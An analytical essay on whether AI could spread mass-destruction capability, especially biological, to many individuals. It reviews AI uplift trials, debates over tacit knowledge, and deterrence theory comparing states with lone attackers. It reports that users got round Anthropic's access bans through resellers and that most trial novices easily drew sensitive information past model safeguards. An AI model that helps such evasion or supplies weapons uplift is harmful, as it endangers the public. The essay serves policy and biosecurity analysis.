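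But people who choose weapons for their simplicity and reliability would choose differently if other weapons became simple and reliable. The September 11 hijackers used knives and passenger planes to kill nearly 3,000 people. Their attack is good evidence that terrorists don't need exotic weapons, but the use of simple ones is poor evidence that terrorists don't want mass death.

The restraint of skilled people would be better evidence that few want mass destruction, but there hasn't been enough of it to prove much. If Righetti's 89,000 people had all been capable for the past ten years, that would make 890,000 person-years without an engineered epidemic. The usual statistical upper limit on the yearly rate per person would then be about one in 300,000. A rate of one in a million is quite compatible with this record, since it would give a 41 per cent chance of no epidemic. Most of those people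 probably became capable only recently, so the true number of person-years is smaller and the upper limit is higher.

Another approach is to look at people who can already kill many strangers at once. Airline pilots are the clearest case, since only their own will keeps them from crashing the plane. Between 1990 and 2024, investigators in at least one country attributed each of five airliner crashes to a pilot's actions: Royal Air Maroc in 1994, SilkAir in 1997, EgyptAir in 1999, LAM Mozambique in 2013 and Germanwings in 2015. Others dispute some of these findings. The five crashes killed about 540 people besides the pilots, almost exactly as many as all the attacks in Binder's database over the same period. If airlines employed 250,000 pilots on average (a rough guess), the rate was about one crash a year for every 1.75 million pilots.

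Mass shootings give a lower figure. In a typical recent year, the United States has had roughly six public shootings in which the gunman killed at least four people, and about 80 million American adults own a gun. That is around one owner in 13 million per year.

Neither rate applies directly to mass destruction. A pilot needs a few minutes and a gunman perhaps a few weeks, and both kill far fewer people than a mass-destruction capability could. Many of the pilots apparently wanted mainly to die. Anyone who had to work for months would have many more chances to lose interest, get caught or change their mind, so the rate for a difficult weapon should be lower, perhaps much lower. The rate for an easy weapon might not be lower, because an attacker who could kill from a distance, without facing the victims or dying with them, would need less resolve than a gunman does.

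If the rates are even roughly right, the objection is sound for a capability that stays with a few thousand specialists but fails for one that everybody has. At the gun owners' rate, a million people with a mass-destruction capability would carry out about one attack every 13 years, and all 8.3 billion people would carry out more than 600 a year. If the number of people who have it is somewhere in between, whether the objection holds depends on how hard the capability is to use.

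Some violent people of the kind Amodei describes already use chatbots. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose account its systems had flagged for scenarios involving gun violence, Mother Jones (2026) reported. The company decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Eight months later the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. One case is not enough to estimate how common such people are, and Van Rootselaar used a gun, not a weapon of mass destruction.

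### People who would end humanity

The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to list the kinds of people who would press a doomsday button if they had one. Some are apocalyptic believers, like Asahara, who think that destroying the world will bring on a better one. Some are led to it by a moral theory, for example that nothing matters except ending suffering, which the end of all life would achieve. Others are radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without people. The last group shares no doctrine but hates everyone, and includes school shooters who wrote that they wanted to kill the whole human race.

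The typology helps rebut the claim that no sane motive exists, because several of these people were sane and had reasons. It doesn't show how many people would act on such reasons. Nearly everybody who holds one of these beliefs does nothing about it, and some wouldn't kill everyone even if they could. Kaczynski, for instance, wanted to bring down industrial society, not to exterminate the species. But the list is too short to cover attacks that kill thousands, which can have motives unrelated to human extinction. Aum appears to have attacked the Tokyo subway largely to disrupt an expected police raid.

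David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks that writers on existential risk have greatly exaggerated the threat from such people. In the biology posts of his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, that sophisticated groups are the least likely to want this, and that a pathogen able to do it would be extraordinarily hard to make. He is particularly critical of Toby Ord's estimate of a one in thirty chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and says that people who make such claims need to give more evidence than they have. His case is strong for extinction, which has no precedent and whose estimates rest mostly on judgement. It is weaker for an attack that kills thousands or even a million people, because that would require neither a pathogen that could kill everyone nor an attacker who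 wanted to.

The wager between Rees and Pinker came to depend on whether Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. It might have been a small test of this kind of scepticism, but it ended in an argument about rules. In December 2024 Ridley, a science writer who leans towards the leak theory, wrote that the two men would settle at the end of the year and that Rees would probably pay, which Ridley thought was the wrong result. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, answered that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, even if the parties later change their minds. He said that arguments for both a leak and a natural origin had influenced him. If Rees paid on those terms, it would mean only that nobody had established a leak by the deadline.

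### The scientists in Anthropic's report

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

Three cases involved viruses. One group sought help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and a third user had Claude take about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The other two cases concerned the computer design of venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, although one researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities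 vague in progress reports. The users got round Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, some with help from resellers who hid where the traffic came from.

All of them were working scientists. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and it withheld their names and countries because it feared endangering them. It had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

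Outside experts disagreed about how alarming this was. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that the cases were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. He pointed out that the viruses are real public health threats and that the American military studies infectious diseases too. He acknowledged that the secrecy might be a sign of a weapons programme, but said it might equally come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers and could not get them legally.

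Koblentz is more persuasive in arguing that the cases prove very little about intent. Even if Weber is right, the people involved were state-backed professionals who already had much of the ability, not the loners whose motives are in dispute. Their prominence doesn't show that malicious amateurs don't exist, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than a representative sample, and its classifiers aim to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

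Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that users do not announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want a weapon to kill everybody. Anthropic adds that a user who did so would probably be unsophisticated, since a capable one would hide the purpose. A count of untrained people who ask for this kind of help, and of how many keep trying after a refusal, would be more direct evidence on whether few people want mass destruction or few are able to cause it.

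## Whether AI gives unskilled people the ability

If hardly anyone has killed thousands of people because hardly anyone could, we need to know what people have lacked and whether an AI model can supply it. Premise 2, that a general-purpose technology could give very many people the capability, depends on the answer.

### What has kept the ability scarce

A would-be attacker has to know what to do. He also needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. He needs materials, equipment and money, and he has to keep working for months or years without anybody noticing.

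An AI model is best at supplying knowledge. It can explain a textbook at whatever level the reader needs and spot mistakes that might set a beginner back by weeks. It can't supply materials, equipment or money, though it may make a project cheaper. Aum Shinrikyo had a man with doctoral training in virology, and a group with a good enough model might not need one. With fewer accomplices, there are also fewer people who might reveal the plan. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can search the conversations, as OpenAI did before it banned Van Rootselaar. No company can do this if the attacker runs an open-weight model at home.

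Models have also begun to operate other software. Biologists predict how proteins behave and design new ones with specialist programs that normally take an expert to run. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models as agents, meaning that they could use a computer as well as answer questions. Many scored at or near 80 per cent on questions about which program suited a given job, but they did worse on questions that described a realistic project. They could operate the two programs the RAND team chose, though most could not do so consistently. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might not know how to get better results.

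### Why most of the argument concerns biology

Advice helps most when lack of skill is the main obstacle, which depends on the weapon. Even if an AI model explained the physics of a nuclear bomb perfectly, a private person would still lack the plutonium or enriched uranium to build one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that in biology the starting materials are abundant in nature and the equipment is common, so lack of skill is one of the main things that stops a novice.

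Chemical weapons fall in between. They take less hands-on skill than biological ones, as Aum found, but killing thousands takes large quantities and an effective way of spreading them. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, would probably cause more fear and contamination than death. Only a contagious organism copies itself, which is the property that worried Joy. Harvard's Belfer Center concluded in August 2026 that biological risks increasingly resemble "a hybrid of the nuclear and cyber domains". That seems right, because an epidemic could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, and starting one depends heavily on skill, as hacking does.

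### Skill that manuals leave out

Two scholars of weapons programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, gave the best-known reasons for doubting that published knowledge is enough. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes and found that even well-funded state laboratories struggled to reproduce one another's work from documents. Success depended on experienced people working together for years under managers who let them share what they knew. Vogel examined a 2002 experiment in which American scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA, and found that it relied on craft skills that the published paper did not convey.

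Aum's failure with biological weapons only partly fits this account, because the group probably lacked a harmful strain, which was as much a problem of materials as of skill.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. The classification they use has three types: weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but often hasn't, somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, and communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks or months, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires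 only the basic skills.

As evidence that many people can learn those skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year. But nearly all of these people had teachers and a working laboratory, and they weren't hiding what they were doing.

Unlike a manual, an interactive assistant can discuss why an attempt went wrong and look at a photograph of the result. It would mostly be offering weak tacit knowledge, which it could have absorbed from thousands of papers and forum posts, and the user would still have to practise. Communal knowledge is harder to assess, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from states that wanted large, dependable arsenals. A small group that wanted a single attack might need much less coordination.

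### Plans and written answers

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the tools already available. Early attempts to measure it relied on written plans. In a 2024 study, RAND compared attack plans that people wrote using only the internet with plans that people wrote using both the internet and an AI model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". The participants used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to help. The finding is now out of date because developers have since replaced those models several times.

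In December 2025 RAND published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). They talked with three models from 2024 and reported that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They concluded that such models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They also argued that tacit knowledge may matter less than people think, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Breivik, who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. But he is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and recipes work more reliably in chemistry than in biology. Brent and McKelvey's work is good evidence about the advice models give, but because it had no comparison group and no novice tried to carry out the instructions, it is poor evidence about what an untrained person could do with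 that advice.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked at a computer on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with the models were about four times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval, 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

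Planning seems to have improved as well. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), controlled trials have found that people with modest scientific backgrounds write significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they have a frontier model. The Commission adds that "that gap closed" within months as new models appeared, presumably the gap between these people and experts. It names no trials and gives no figures. Anthropic has published figures from a 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully viable.

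### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test than writing a plan, which only has to convince a grader. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory biology experience. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet completed a harmless three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt can't be relied on, because the team reports one further success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Staff also helped people who got stuck. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech had often told volunteers to press a red button on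 machines that didn't have one.

The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher, to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

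Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), which were collected before the results came in. Almost all of them expected more people to complete the tasks.

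| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest out.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If such gains multiplied from step to step, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model, the chance of completing five steps would rise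 more than fivefold. But the estimate for the whole core sequence was only about 1.3, perhaps because the same able people tend to succeed at several tasks.

The results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected one core task to depend on learning from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the people with only the internet managed it, as did 69 per cent of those with AI. This supports Jia and colleagues. Yet more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the full sequence. The 39 sessions came to 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, whereas a determined attacker might spend a year. An attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and find materials, both of which Active Site provided.

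### Why the tests disagree

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. The participants in Active Site's trial mostly failed even though they had access to o3.

One reason is that experts write the questions in such tests. They use the right terms and include the facts that matter, whereas a novice may not know which facts matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model. In the one task with enough successes to check, heavier users of AI did no better than light users. The people with AI and those without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because they needed to watch someone do the work. In a planning exercise the user also has to get the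 knowledge out of the model, but a mistake only lowers the score, whereas a mistake in a laboratory can kill the cells.

The models caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of one core task, using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. One step, done entirely on a computer, was to choose the right starting materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on work, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41 per cent compared with the 21 per cent implied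 by the original count.

If all 60 had started correctly and then succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the rest of the work. Seventeen people chose correctly and still failed, so the practical barrier is real. But wrong advice could account for many of the failures at this task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also give better answers to badly worded questions, which matters most for novices. Nobody has yet shown that better advice helps novices succeed, but the trial's null result is now a poor guide to the effect of current models.

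The trial by Hong and colleagues went out of date quickly. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by November Anthropic alone had released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from GovAI, recommends running such trials every six months. It also warns that nobody knows yet whether they overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world, and calls for work on trials with experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. They have less to learn than novices, so AI might make them capable first, and a trial with undergraduates would not detect this.

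### The position in late 2026

In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on safeguards, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She could mean that AI has not crossed the most dangerous thresholds, or that it has not crossed most of the dangerous ones, in which case it may have crossed a few.

Anthropic thinks its own models have crossed at least one threshold. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thought the model still fell short of the threshold for new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, the public version, could give a malicious actor who got past its protections capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Anthropic's *System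 Card* (2026) of 1 September states that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. The company held this view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept strong biology safeguards for general users when it released version 5.2 in November.

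A person with a basic technical background is not unskilled, so these judgements don't go as far as Amodei's fear about the disturbed loner. They still weaken the case for relying on a scarcity of skilled people. At the 2022 rate, American universities award more than a million biology degrees in eight years. If AI made one in ten of those graduates capable, it would more than double Righetti's baseline of 89,000 people who could engineer a virus. But meaningful help isn't necessarily enough to make someone capable, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many people would become capable with its models' help.

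Expert opinion has also moved towards concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The figure doesn't show how many thought AI already increases the risk.

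The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed were less worried. After seeing Active Site's results, they lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, so 7 per cent may prove too low. If a repeat found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, they would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to only roughly double the danger, which is reasonable if materials, secrecy and willingness also limit the number of attacks.

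## Why individuals are said to differ from states

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no government has used one in war since August 1945. People who doubt that governments could cope as well with weapons of mass destruction in private hands usually cite Premise 3, that nobody can deter small actors in the way that states deter one another. Its defenders point to several differences. States are few, and they have land and people to lose. Their attacks seem easier to trace. Advisers, laws and chains of command can stop a leader, whereas someone acting alone needs nobody's agreement. Individuals also vary more in what they want than governments do.

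### What deterrence requires

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished deterrence from defence. A country defends itself by making an attack too difficult to succeed, and deters an attack by threatening the attacker with a punishment that "more than cancels your gains", even if it could not stop the attack.

As a rough formula, a threat deters an attacker when

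q × C > G,

where G is what he hopes to gain, C is what the punishment would cost him, and q is the chance, in his own estimate, that somebody will find and punish him. For a government facing nuclear retaliation, C may be all of its large cities, so even a small q is enough. Waltz thought this made nuclear weapons unlike any others. Leaders who start a conventional war expect to suffer only so much even if they lose, but leaders who start a nuclear war can't be sure that their country will survive.

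An attacker who plans to die has already accepted most of C, the loss he would suffer if punished. He may still care about his family or his cause, but few democracies would punish his relatives, and a famous death might help the cause. An anonymous attacker may have plenty to lose, but he expects q, the chance of being caught, to be close to zero. Better forensic work raises q, which helps deter people who hope to get away with it but does little to deter people whose C is tiny.

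The threatened punishment also has to depend on what the person does. Someone who expects to be punished whatever he does gains nothing by holding back. Aum Shinrikyo already expected a police raid when it attacked the Tokyo subway, so the prospect of punishment may have helped cause the attack.

Some analysts use "deterrence" more broadly. According to Axios, RAND's August 2026 study of AI-enabled biological attacks counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a strategy for the United States around a similar idea. Waltz would have called this defence, which may be more useful than deterrence against small actors because it doesn't depend on punishing anyone. Good vaccines and early warning could discourage even a suicidal or anonymous attacker, provided he cares whether his attack works.

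### Finding out who did it

Satellites and radar can show where a missile came from, but an outbreak of disease may not even look like an attack. When the Rajneeshees poisoned salad bars in Oregon, health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Investigators established that the poisoning was deliberate about a year later, after the group's guru had publicly accused some of his own followers. The FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters.

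CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that most people expect any use of biological weapons to be covert. Deterrence would then depend heavily on detecting an attack and attributing it in time, and CGSR thinks AI can help with both.

But states can also conceal what they have done. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. How easily investigators can trace an attack therefore depends on the weapon at least as much as on who uses it. The wrong party could also be blamed. The Hoover Institution has described a scenario in which a faked attack, with no real virus, serves to justify sanctions or military action.

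In one respect, individuals are easier to deter than states. Once the police know who a murderer is, they can usually arrest him, but a government that identifies a nuclear-armed state as its attacker may not dare to retaliate. So q, the chance of being both found and punished, can be low for a state even if everybody knows what it did.

### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

Waltz held that weapons of mass destruction make their owners careful. He argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make war less likely. Britain and France had blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory, but Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious over Cuba. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" he asked. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990), he called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". He extended this argument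 beyond rich democracies. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, he thought that a nuclear Iraq would be more cautious than a non-nuclear one.

Nearly every step of Waltz's argument, however, relies on something that states have and individuals lack. The most obvious example is cities, because he measured the force of a nuclear threat by how many cities the other side could destroy, and a private person has none. He also doubted that factions in a civil war would use nuclear weapons, because he could not see whom they would target or how it would help them gain power, but a man who hates everyone could target anyone and need not want power.

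Waltz also relied on nuclear weapons being hard to make. A nuclear programme takes years and needs capable administrators and technicians, so he expected that the least stable governments, which are busy surviving from day to day, would not start one. A technology that made mass destruction easy would remove this filter. He counted on the weapons spreading slowly, too. By his count, seven states had acquired them in the first 35 years, and he called this slow pace "fortunate" because rapid change can be unsettling. The largest number of nuclear states he mentioned for the future was eighteen. An AI model that gave people a mass-destruction capability could add more holders than that within a minute of its release.

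Finally, he assumed that governments would control the weapons. In a passage about alliances, he wrote that only a national authority could be entrusted with the decision to use them, since it might be a decision to commit suicide. Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to be relaxed about a tenth nuclear state, but not about an individual with nuclear weapons.

### Sagan's doubts about states

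Waltz later defended his view in a book-length debate, Waltz and Sagan's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. His opponent, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, thought he was too optimistic even about states. In his chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan set out three requirements for stable nuclear deterrence:

1. A state must not attack its rival while the rival is still building its first weapons.
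2. Each side must have weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so that it could retaliate.
3. Nobody must set off a weapon by accident or without authority.

Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet these requirements because it is plainly in their interest. Sagan replied that military organisations, rather than states, handle nuclear weapons, and that these organisations have routines, rivalries and interests of their own. He argued that officers are more likely than civilian leaders to favour preventive war because they are trained to concentrate on defeating the enemy, like plans that let them take the initiative, and regard the postwar world as the politicians' job. Large organisations also run on standard procedures, which people follow even when the procedures no longer fit the situation.

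One incident from the Cuban missile crisis shows the sort of thing he feared, a chain of errors that Kennedy's caution did nothing to prevent. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty system rang the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters before an officer could stop them.

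Sagan treated the United States as a hard test of his theory, because it has a professional military under strong civilian control. He expected worse results where the army governs, or where civilian leaders fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty rather than competence. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, he examined the two countries in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*.

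Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate "a completely unfair fight", since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Eighty years without a nuclear attack is also weaker evidence for Waltz than it sounds. If we count each nuclear state's years separately, they total a little over 500 since Nagasaki. With no attacks in that time, the usual statistical upper limit on the yearly rate is about one in 170 per state. At that rate, nine states would together have a 5 per cent chance of at least one attack each year. The true rate may well be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record.

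Individuals still don't look like better custodians. A private person has no officer corps with its own agenda, but he also can't use Sagan's remedies, which all take more than one person: civilian control with checks and balances, small arsenals, and warheads kept apart from their missiles by a separate civilian organisation.

### Numbers and incentives

Bostrom explains the difference between states and individuals without assuming that governments are wise. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, he says, this would not be very alarming if there were a handful of such actors, but it would be if there were many millions.

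With states, Bostrom worries about incentives. He defines a Type-2a vulnerability as a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. His main example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and missile submarines were especially hard to destroy. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have destroyed the other and come through relatively unscathed, so each would have had reason to strike for fear that the other was about to.

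The leaders in this story want to protect their countries, as most leaders do, and none wants the end of the world. They all face the same incentive at once, so screening out bad characters wouldn't help. The small number of states wouldn't help much either. If their incentives gave each of nine states a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, the expected number of attacks would be the same as from 90,000 individuals who each had a one-in-a-million chance.

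Keeping a technology from individuals does not address this problem. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, warn that AI could give both states and non-state actors more destabilising weapons and that it complicates the usual thinking about arms races and strategic stability. A government could withhold a dangerous AI model from every private citizen and still use it to look for a rival's submarines.

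### What states have done

The obvious objection to trusting states is their record. States carried out every known nuclear, chemical or biological attack that killed thousands of people. The American bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people, and Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed about 5,000. The confirmed deaths in Binder's database of non-state attacks total far fewer than either figure. States have also run by far the largest weapons programmes. The Soviet biological programme, which CNAS (2024) calls "shockingly large", employed tens of thousands of people, and the Soviet government expanded it after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

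The theory of deterrence explains some of this. Neither Japan in 1945 nor the people of Halabja could retaliate with similar weapons. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired conventional missiles at Israel but didn't use its chemical weapons, and fear of retaliation is a common explanation, though not the only one. A state's territory and population give it a reason to be careful with enemies who can retaliate, but this doesn't protect its own citizens or anyone else too weak to do so. The Hoover Institution's list of ways that states might use biology in future includes counterinsurgency, targeted assassination and terror in the name of "regime security", all directed mainly at people who can't retaliate.

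Large biological attacks by states look less likely. CNAS doubts that any state will mount one soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. In a 2025 article on a CGSR reading list, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology don't automatically lead to new national weapons programmes.

A chain of command also does not always restrain the person at the top. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and a dictator may face even less resistance. In March 1945 Hitler, who by then had little left to lose, ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and many local officials mostly failed to carry it out. The main difference between Hitler and a suicidal attacker was that he needed other people to carry out the destruction. But officers ordered to launch missiles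 have only minutes in which to resist, rather than the weeks that Hitler's subordinates had.

State programmes also train the insiders who may later act alone. Without his job in an army laboratory, Ivins would probably have been no more dangerous than most people with a grudge. State programmes can also have accidents, which no threat of punishment can reliably prevent. *It's not just misuse* (Atlantic Council, 2026) describes accidental releases as already a serious vulnerability. Robert Kadlec, whose work is also on CGSR's list, thinks governments should treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research as a security problem.

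Wider access would probably make accidents more common. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* reports accidents in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. It predicts that AI will bring in more "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who intend no harm but lack the means to work safely.

Governments' record is a very good reason not to trust them with these weapons, but a much weaker reason to let individuals have them. Individuals have killed fewer people partly because they have lacked the capability. Arming them would add new holders without disarming any state. Whether private possession would restrain governments is a separate question.

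### Easier to block or easier to deter

RAND's August study, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, applies the contrast between individuals and states to policy. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the RAND study sorts would-be attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's.

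The RAND team found a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. Governments may be able to block a lone person with little training by cutting off information and materials, but they would struggle to deter ideologically driven groups. They mostly can't block a state programme, which has its own scientists and suppliers, but they can deter it more easily. The study covers only events about ten times the scale of Covid-19 or worse. Smaller attacks would generally take less skill and material, so blocking might work less well against them.

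This makes premise 3 less alarming, because a government's inability to deter loners matters less if it can stop them in other ways. But cutting off information and materials is itself a way of withholding the capability. A government that let everyone have the capability would give up its most effective method against small actors and rely on deterrence, which works least well against them.

### Where Aum belongs

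Most differences between individuals and states are matters of degree, and many attackers fall between the two. During the First World War, the German-American doctor Anton Dilger grew anthrax and glanders bacteria in a basement, with help from his brother and sister, to infect horses and mules being shipped from American ports to Europe. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, he was coordinating with the German General Staff. He would have looked like a small actor to his neighbours, but a state had chosen his targets, and anyone who traced the attacks to Germany could have held its government responsible.

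Some groups have a state that shelters them and can be punished for it. After September 11 the United States overthrew the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda, which may have made other governments more reluctant to host such groups. But governing territory doesn't always make a group cautious. Islamic State governed millions of people at its height and still used mustard gas.

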